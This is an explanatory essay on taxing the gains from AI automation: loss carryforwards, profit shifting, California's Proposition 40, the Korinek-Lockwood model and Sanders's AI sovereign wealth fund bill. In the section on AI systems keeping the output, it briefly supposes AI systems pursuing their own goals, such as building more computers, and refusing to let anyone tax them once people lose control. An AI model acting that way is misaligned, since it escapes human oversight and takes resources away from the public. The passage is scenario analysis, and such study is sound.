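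The United States doesn't normally refund a company's losses, but lets it deduct them from later profits. These deductions can offset up to 80 percent of taxable income in any year and never expire. A company with $20 billion in past losses that then earned $10 billion a year would pay tax on only $2 billion in each of the first two years. Over three years it would pay $2.1 billion on $30 billion of profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have both had large operating losses, so a profit tax could bring in little from them for some time after they become profitable. Gordon and Patel say windfall taxes might also take years to raise much money.

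A VAT and a cash-flow tax become almost the same when a firm has hardly any workers. Both let a firm deduct its purchases, but only a cash-flow tax lets it deduct wages. If each firm's yearly spending on equipment equals its depreciation, Firm A has a VAT base of $750 million and a cash-flow base of $150 million. Firm B's bases are $410 million and $400 million. A large difference remains because a VAT applies where the customers are, while profit taxes usually apply where the company reports its profit.

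### Profits that move and land that doesn't

An automated firm's most valuable assets may be software and the rights to it, which can belong to a subsidiary anywhere. Suppose Firm B is based in a country with a 21 percent corporate tax, but its software belongs to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax. If the subsidiary charges Firm B a $300 million license fee, Firm B's taxable profit at home drops from $400 million to $100 million and its tax from $84 million to $21 million. Tax authorities require related companies to charge each other what an outsider would pay, but unique software may have no outside price for comparison.

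Wamhoff and colleagues note that technology companies have been especially aggressive about reporting profits in tax havens, and they expect AI companies to do the same unless Congress stops them. They point to bills from Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and Bernie Sanders that would tax offshore profits more heavily when foreign governments tax them too lightly.

More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a global minimum tax, and dozens have since adopted it. It applies to multinationals with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15 percent in some country, that country can collect the difference. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if that country doesn't either, then other countries where the group operates can. In the example, the minimum tax on the $300 million would be about $45 million, so moving the profit would save Firm B $18 million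 instead of $63 million. The deductions for payroll and physical assets would reduce the tax only slightly, because the subsidiary has hardly any of either.

The minimum tax is now weaker for American groups. In January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt them from the charges that their home country or third countries would impose, because the United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits. American groups still owe any minimum tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. The American minimum has a lower rate, about 12.6 to 14 percent, and it combines profits from all foreign countries, so high taxes in one can make up for low taxes in another. An American AI company can therefore gain more from a tax haven than a European company can.

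Land can't move, and taxing its unimproved value doesn't reduce the supply of land. Korinek and Lockwood extend this argument to orbital slots for satellites and deposits of the rare earths used in computing hardware. But some assets that look fixed in supply may not be, since a heavy tax on rare earth deposits would discourage companies from looking for new ones. Governments have had little reason to distinguish fixed assets from ordinary capital while capital earned only about a third of national income, but they have more reason to as capital's share grows.

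### Gains that owners never realize

Corporate tax is usually the largest tax on a founder who keeps shares and takes little pay. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) used company filings to estimate taxes on the company wealth of Larry Page, Sergey Brin, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang from 2019 to 2025. Their companies paid 16.6 percent of profits in corporate tax and distributed only 3.7 percent of after-tax profits as dividends.

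The four men's wealth grew by $723 billion over those seven years, but they sold so little stock that they realized only $11.8 billion in taxable gains. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no Alphabet stock and got no dividends. Each owed California 13.3 cents a year in income tax on a $1 salary, though his share of Alphabet's profit for the three years was about $10 billion.

Including corporate tax, the four paid 19.5 percent of their economic income, which Boll and colleagues define as personal income plus each owner's share of undistributed profits. The American average was 31.4 percent. The four paid only 3.8 percent of their increase in wealth, but that comparison is less fair because share prices rose largely on expectations of higher profits, and the companies will owe corporate tax on those profits if they earn them.

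Congress could raise the corporate tax rate. At 35 percent, the rate until 2018, Firm B would owe $140 million instead of $84 million. With full expensing in place, the increase would fall mainly on economic rent and on profits from investments that the company has already deducted. Wamhoff and colleagues see a stronger corporate tax as a backup because directly taxing wealthy shareholders is technically and legally difficult.

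Congress could also tax shareholders' gains before they sell. Suppose a founder holds $100 million of shares that grow by 8 percent a year for 30 years, and the tax rate on gains is 23.8 percent. If the government taxes the gain every year, the founder ends up with $590 million. If it taxes the gain only when the founder sells after 30 years, the founder ends up with $791 million. If the founder dies before selling, the heirs get just over $1 billion and owe no income tax on the gain. Senator Wyden's Billionaires Income Tax Act would tax gains on traded shares every year. According to Wamhoff and colleagues, owners of assets that are hard to value could still wait until they sold, but would then pay extra to cancel the benefit of the delay.

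Another proposal would tax money that the rich borrow against their shares. Boll and colleagues found that this would raise the four founders' personal income taxes by only about 20 percent, because Zuckerberg was the only one who had pledged shares as collateral, and he had done so in just one year.

### California's Proposition 40

Proposition 40 would have taxed wealth. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 40* (2026), anyone with more than $1 billion who lived in California on January 1, 2026, would have owed a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth, with real estate, pensions and retirement accounts mostly excluded. The tax would have been due in 2027, but people could have spread it over five years at extra cost. Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care.

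The rate rose gradually from zero on a fortune of $1 billion to 5 percent on $1.1 billion, and it applied to the whole fortune. Someone whose wealth grew from $1 billion to $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million, more than half of the increase. For larger fortunes, the tax was small compared with recent gains. Boll and colleagues found that the wealth of California's billionaires grew by 144 percent between 2023 and 2025 and reached $2.3 trillion by mid-2026.

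Proposition 40 resembled the one-time wealth tax in Korinek and Lockwood's equivalence. Such a tax doesn't discourage saving if nobody expects it and everyone believes it will never return. Korinek and Lockwood don't treat it as a practical policy, because a government that has taxed wealth once may do it again, and because people may see it as expropriation. Opponents in California likewise argued that billionaires would expect more such taxes and leave.

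NPR's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026) explains that economists disagreed about how much the tax would raise. Boll, Saez and Zucman estimated about $100 billion, which is 5 percent of $2.3 trillion, or $115 billion, minus a tenth for avoidance and earlier departures. Joshua Rauh and Benjamin Jaros calculated that the state would lose $39 billion. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) reports that they expected $30 billion in revenue, partly because nearly 30 percent of the taxable wealth had already left. They then subtracted the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay.

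The state would end up $39 billion worse off after collecting $30 billion only if it lost income tax worth $69 billion today. But Boll and colleagues estimate that California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year, so even if they all left, the loss would take more than 21 years to reach $69 billion. Rauh and Jaros assume that billionaires have higher taxable incomes. Boll and colleagues base their lower figure on a study that matched the richest Americans to their tax returns, which is better evidence, although Saez also advised on the design of the measure.

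The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and to reduce income tax revenue by probably less than $1 billion a year. At $1 billion a year, the loss would take 30 years to cancel out $30 billion. The state would therefore probably have come out ahead, but by much less than $100 billion if the departures continued or a court struck down the residency date.

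Most of this wealth is easy to value, because about two thirds of it is in large holdings of publicly traded stock. But the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favors lower taxes, argued that drafting errors in how the measure valued shares with extra votes could push the real rate far above 5 percent for some founders, according to InvestmentNews' *California's billionaire tax would cost more than 5%, warns think tank*. Supporters of the measure said the group had misread it.

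Paying the tax could also have weakened founders' control of their companies. In October, Zuckerberg agreed to stay in California for eight years unless circumstances changed materially. In return, Newsweek reports, Meta gave him non-voting shares he could sell to pay the tax. Page and Brin had started moving away before the January cutoff. Their departure doesn't reduce Alphabet's California corporate tax, because the state taxes a company's profit according to its sales there.

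Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the count of November 9. The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, about ten times as much as supporters, and over $100 million of it came from Brin. The same voters made higher income tax rates on the top 2 percent of earners permanent (Croucher 2026, *California’s Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox*). Those rates collect a lot from highly paid employees but almost nothing from a founder who never sells shares.

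Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and other personal property. It led by 2.6 points with 96 percent of votes counted, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires spent $159 million on that campaign. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, according to CalMatters' *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), but it would now have to change the state constitution again.

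Proposition 42 doesn't bind Congress, and a national tax would be harder to escape by moving. But the US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and lawyers disagree about whether a wealth tax is direct. Zucman, a leading supporter of wealth taxes, writes that past ones in other countries have mostly been "abject failures", NPR reports. He and his colleagues have tried to design new ones that avoid those problems.

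### Should governments spare the normal return?

An annual wealth tax takes a larger share of normal returns than of high ones. A 1 percent tax takes a fifth of the income from an asset that earns 5 percent, but only a thirtieth from one that earns 30 percent. Anyone who wants to tax rents and leave ordinary investment alone would want the opposite.

The case for exempting the normal return from tax is that taxing it penalizes people more the longer they save. At 5 percent interest, $100 grows to $163 in ten years and $432 in thirty. A 30 percent tax on the interest reduces these amounts to $141 and $281, so the saver loses 13 percent after ten years and 35 percent after thirty. A consumption tax takes the same percentage however long the saver waits to spend.

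Korinek and Lockwood prove that a government which taxes the normal return could replace that tax with a higher consumption tax without making anyone worse off. The proof requires strong assumptions. People must all respond to interest rates in the same way, keep the same relative earning power throughout their lives and be able to borrow freely. The government must also be able to raise the consumption tax as far as necessary. If evasion or politics limits the consumption tax and wealth is unequal, some tax on the normal return is desirable in their model.

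Other economists would tax capital income anyway. Korinek and Lockwood cite Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez, who in 2011 recommended taxing it without an exemption for the normal return. Gordon and Patel argue that heavier taxes on capital income would do more for the federal budget than a special tax on AI. Weinzierl adds that taxes also make people see their economic system as legitimate. Nearly every country taxes dividends, interest and corporate profits despite the theory against doing so. He thinks the gain in legitimacy may far outweigh the lost investment, especially if AI makes a few owners extremely rich.

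Both camps would tax rents, so they disagree less about a company whose profit is mostly rent. Tax officials often can't tell rent from the normal return, so they have to tax both at one rate. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate is then higher than it would be without rents, and that it rises with the rents' share of income and with how unequally people own them. The argument for taxing capital income is therefore strongest if AI companies earn large monopoly profits and a consumption tax is hard to enforce. If competition keeps their returns near normal, a consumption tax with a rebate is the better choice.

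### When AI systems keep the output

The case for consumption taxes assumes that people eventually consume what the economy produces. Korinek and Lockwood therefore divide the future into two stages.

| | Labor taxes | Consumption taxes | Capital taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Main | Supporting | Supporting |
| Stage 1: people hardly work but still consume | Irrelevant | Main | Supporting |
| Stage 2: AI systems absorb much of the output | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Main |

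In the first stage, consumption taxes could be much higher than today. Economists mainly worry that high taxes discourage work, and work would no longer matter much. Evasion and untaxed activities at home would then limit how high these taxes could go.

The second stage could arise if a few owners consumed all they wanted and reinvested the rest of their income, or if AI systems pursued goals of their own, such as building more computers. In either case, the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, including its normal return.

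In the simplest version of the model, the best yearly tax is the 4 percent described earlier. The general formula is

τ = 1 − β^σ × G^(σ − 1),

where β is the weight people give to next year compared with this year, G is the factor by which the capital would grow in a year without the tax, and σ is people's willingness to postpone consumption. With β at 0.96 and σ at 1, the tax is 4 percent however fast the capital grows. If σ is 0.5, which Korinek and Lockwood consider more realistic, and the capital grows by 20 percent a year, the tax is about 11 percent. People in the future will be much richer anyway, so people today have less reason to leave the capital untouched for them.

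The corporate income tax could be a starting point for taxing AI capital, since it already applies to legal entities that aren't people. But its deductions for depreciation and interest mostly exempt the normal return on investment, and a tax on AI capital would have to cover that return.

Weinzierl is less worried than Korinek and Lockwood as long as people still control the AI systems, because governments already know how to tax capital, and slower investment would matter little in a world of abundance. He doubts taxation would matter much if people have lost control, because he sees no reason the AI systems would let anyone tax them.

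## Could the public own part of the AI companies instead?

The main argument for giving the public shares in AI companies is that a shareholder's part of the profit is the same whether a company employs 5,000 people or twenty, so the income wouldn't shrink as wages do. But the companies would have to make a profit, and the public would receive cash only when the companies paid dividends or the government sold shares. The leading bill in Congress would take half of every large AI company without paying for it. It would probably take nothing from Firm B, the invented company with twenty workers, because Firm B uses AI but doesn't sell it.

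### A public stake compared with a higher profit tax

Firm B earns $400 million before tax and has $316 million left after the 21 percent corporate tax. Suppose the government could either raise the tax rate to 31 percent or own 10 percent of the shares. The table shows how much each option would bring in over a year.

| What Firm B does with its profit | Extra cash from the tax | Cash from the stake | Rise in the stake's value |
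|---|---|---|---|
| Pays it all out | $40m | $31.6m | None |
| Keeps it in the bank | $40m | None | $31.6m |
| Spends it all on computers | None that year | None | About $31.6m |
| Moves $300m to a tax haven, then pays it all out | $10m | $37.9m | None |

If Firm B pays out its profit, the tax raises more than the stake, because the public's one-tenth share comes out of what is left after corporate tax. If Firm B keeps its profit, only the tax brings in cash. If it spends that profit on computers, full expensing delays the tax, while the stake gives the public a tenth of what the computers later earn after tax.

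The stake does best when Firm B shifts its profit abroad, at least if no minimum tax applies, because the parent's shareholders also own the foreign subsidiary. *Sharing the Algorithm*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, proposes a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares, and counts this protection against profit shifting among the tax's advantages. A company could no longer report a large profit to its shareholders and none to the tax authority.

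Avi-Yonah (2026) reports in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* that the economist Dean Baker would go further and replace the 21 percent corporate tax with a 21 percent public stake. Baker argues that the government is already a kind of partner, since it takes part of a company's profits and lets the company deduct its losses later. At Firm B, his stake would bring in the same $84 million as the tax if the firm paid out all its profit, and no cash if it paid out none.

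### Which companies Sanders's bill covers

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) in the U.S. Senate on June 18, 2026, basing it on Bearer-Friend and Polcz's idea. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. Like the other pending bills, S. 4825 will lapse in January 2027.

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI data centers, the chips and other hardware for them, advanced robotics, or AI services. "AI services" means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 operations. Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore all owe the tax. Firm B buys its models and computing power from others and sells none of these things, so it would not owe the tax, and its savings from automation would stay with its owners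 and customers.

A company with other lines of business would have to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the fund would get half of the AI business and none of the rest. Alphabet, for example, would have to separate its AI from its search engine, which already uses AI. Read literally, the text would also stop Microsoft from keeping its OpenAI shares, because no company with a non-AI business could hold an AI company.

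### How the fund would get its half

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that each company would issue new shares to the fund. The fund wouldn't buy shares or take them from existing owners. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 for the fund, so an owner of 40 of the original shares would hold 20 percent of the company instead of 40. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

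Part of what Sanders calls a one-time tax would continue. Whenever a company later issued shares, including to its employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number. This would make raising money very expensive.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 billion after the tax, with the fund and the private owners holding $500 million each. The company sells $100 million of new shares to build a data center that will be worth $150 million. The company is then worth $1.15 billion, and the fund's half is worth $575 million. The new investors need $100 million of the other half, which leaves the original owners with $475 million. They lose $25 million even though the investment is good, and would break even only if the data center were worth $200 million, twice its cost.

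If the company borrowed the $100 million instead, the original owners would gain $25 million. The bill would thus push AI companies toward debt, which is risky for businesses with large losses. It would also discourage people from starting AI companies, because the founders would lose half their stake once receipts passed $200 million.

### Who votes and who gets paid

A seven-member commission would vote the fund's shares and choose as many directors as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners with the Senate's consent. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, calls the candidate lists bipartisan, but under the bill the Senate majority leader would draw up four lists and the Speaker of the House three. No more than four commissioners could belong to one party.

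The fund would receive half of every class of shares, so founders with extra votes would lose half their voting power too. If Meta's AI business kept Meta's share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 60.8 percent to 30.4 percent. With 50 percent of the votes, the fund could block a decision but would be just short of a majority. If the company then bought back some of its privately held shares, the fund would have a majority.

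Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent a year, or a little over $1,000 per American. The bill authorizes Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average value each year, less running costs, on direct payments or on things like health care and housing, but it doesn't guarantee any payment. Leddy contrasts this with H.R. 10044, the token tax bill, which specifies much more precisely where its revenue would go.

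The bigger difficulty is finding the cash. Avi-Yonah points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion in dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because private shareholders would get as much as the fund. By comparison, Nvidia's profit last year was $120 billion.

The commission could sell shares instead, although the bill prohibits payouts that would require it to. Avi-Yonah worries that sales would eventually leave no revenue. Selling 5 percent of the holding each year would never exhaust it, and the fund could still grow in dollars if share prices rose faster than that. But its stake in each company would fall from 50 to 25 percent in about 14 years, reducing its voting power.

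### Other ways to share ownership

| | Who bears the cost | Who votes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund that buys shares | Taxpayers | Fund managers | Pays full price for expected profits |
| Tax payable in shares | Existing shareholders | Public commission | Can discourage new investment |
| Individual accounts | Depends on how the government fills them | Account holders or managers | People may sell |
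| Windfall clause | Future shareholders | Nobody new | The company may change its mind |

A fund that buys shares at the market price takes nothing from investors, so it doesn't discourage them. Korinek and Lockwood list such funds among the measures governments could take early, as insurance against not knowing how AI will turn out. But the market price already includes the profits investors expect. If Firm B is worth $4 billion, a 10 percent stake costs $400 million. A government that borrowed the money at 4 percent would pay $16 million a year in interest, about half the $31.6 million it would receive if Firm B paid out all its profit.

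Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once suggested taxing large companies 2.5 percent of their market value each year, payable in shares, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. A fund that kept all the shares would own 22 percent of each company after ten years and half after about 27. If an investment returned 5 percent a year, the tax would take half the return, so it would discourage ordinary investment much as an annual wealth tax does.

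Individual capital accounts would give the shares to people directly. Harpaz (2025) notes that Bearer-Friend and Polcz's tax allows for this. Dividing Sanders's $7 trillion equally would give each American about $20,000 of stock. That would be a large change, since the richest tenth own 93 percent of shares, according to Gardels. A later government would also find it harder to take back 340 million accounts than to redirect one fund. But people who need money would sell first, and ownership could become concentrated again. Congress started something similar on a small scale in 2025, with a $1,000 deposit in a stock market fund for each American child born from 2025 through 2028.

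A windfall clause is a company's promise to share any exceptional profits it makes in the future. If Nvidia had promised a fifth of any yearly profit above $100 billion, it would have owed about $4 billion last year. Because a company owes nothing in ordinary years, the clause barely discourages investment. But it raises no money if AI's gains are spread over many moderately profitable firms.

### What OpenAI proposes

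OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth and could pay its returns directly to them. The fund would invest in both AI companies and the businesses that adopt AI, so unlike Sanders's fund, it could own part of a company like Firm B.

The paper does not specify where the fund's money would come from, saying only that policymakers and AI companies should work out together how to start it. OpenAI describes its ideas as "early and exploratory". According to The Decoder, the paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes on top earners and corporate taxes on AI earnings.

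Altman has since suggested that leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their equity, according to a Financial Times report cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026). If that covered the same companies as Sanders's bill, the stakes would be worth about $700 billion, and paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American roughly $100. President Trump has also said that the government may take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026).

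### Norway, Alaska and Texas

There are about 100 major public investment funds in 67 countries, with $15 trillion between them, according to the sponsor's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. They show that a government can own shares for decades without running the companies. Norway's fund invests only abroad, spreads its money over thousands of companies and may not hold more than 10 percent of any company's voting shares. The Norwegian government aims to spend about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, through the ordinary budget.

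Alaska's fund is the main American model for direct payments. Its yearly dividend was $3,284 per person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's legislature sets the amount, and most of the money it draws from the fund goes to the state budget. The fund holds over $89 billion, or about $120,000 per resident, which is six times what Sanders's fund would hold per American. Yet its 2025 dividend was about the same as the $1,000 he expects. Sanders's bill also leaves the payout to Congress, so Americans couldn't count on getting the full 5 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico mostly use their funds for education.

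Reason (2026) objects that Norway's and Alaska's funds get their money from oil and gas. Those governments had a claim to the oil before anyone drilled for it, whereas private investors paid for AI companies' chips and staff. Sanders replies that AI is a public resource too, because developers trained their models on books, code and conversations that the public produced. That is a reasonable argument for some payment from developers, but it doesn't explain why the payment should be half the company, and it hardly applies to a manufacturer of robots or chips.

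### Control and conflicts of interest

Sanders's commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, expects politics to influence business decisions and suppliers to compete for the White House's favor instead of offering better products.

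Under the bill's safeguards, commissioners could not own shares in AI companies, the president could remove them only for cause, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. But these safeguards don't cover what a director should do when the goals conflict with the payout. For example, an AI company might earn its profit by selling software that replaces call center staff. The same commission would be responsible for those workers' welfare and for the fund that sends them checks.

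Governments that own companies also have a reason to regulate them gently. If a safety rule reduced AI companies' value by 10 percent, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would shrink by about $100 a person. A profit tax gives governments the same reason, as Baker's comparison implies, but voters would notice a smaller check sooner than a drop in corporate tax revenue. Avi-Yonah adds that voters may blame the government if a company it partly owns causes serious harm.

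Avi-Yonah thinks control is the best reason for a stake, and would give the government a "golden share", a special share that carries control rights. The United States already has one in US Steel. The government could hold a golden share without owning much of the company, and a fund meant only to earn income could hold shares without votes. Separating control from income in this way would avoid much of the conflict, though Bearer-Friend and Polcz want the public to have both.

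Owning half of every competitor also reduces the owner's incentive to have them compete. When one AI company cuts its prices to win customers from another, an owner of both gains nothing from the switch and loses from the lower price. American Action Forum notes that federal law generally forbids the same person from being a director of two competing companies. The bill bans the commission from coordinating competitors, but the ban would be hard to enforce when all its directors have the same instructions.

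### Too much in one industry?

Sanders's fund would be nearly half as large as all the world's sovereign wealth funds combined, and it would hold only AI and robotics shares. His office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but the fund would still bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and payments would drop too.

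For workers, though, this concentration may be a useful hedge. If AI replaces many of them, AI companies will probably be worth a lot, and the payments will rise when people need them most. If AI disappoints, the payments will fall but more people will still have their jobs. The hedge fails if an AI crash causes a recession, or if competition passes the savings to customers and leaves AI companies with little profit. A broader fund like OpenAI's would be safer and would include companies that adopt AI, but it would pay out less if AI developers take most of the gains.

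### Can the public rely on a promise?

Voluntary stakes are the easiest kind to arrange and to weaken. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, expect private negotiations to produce shares without votes, or contracts that a later administration could cancel. They also suspect that companies would want lighter regulation in return. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, likewise suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation. A tax would apply to every company on published terms, but it would need to pass Congress and survive in court. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The decision supports taxes in kind, but taking half of a company would be a much larger step.

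A windfall clause is weaker still, because the company keeps its shares and promises money it doesn't yet have. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit shares instead.
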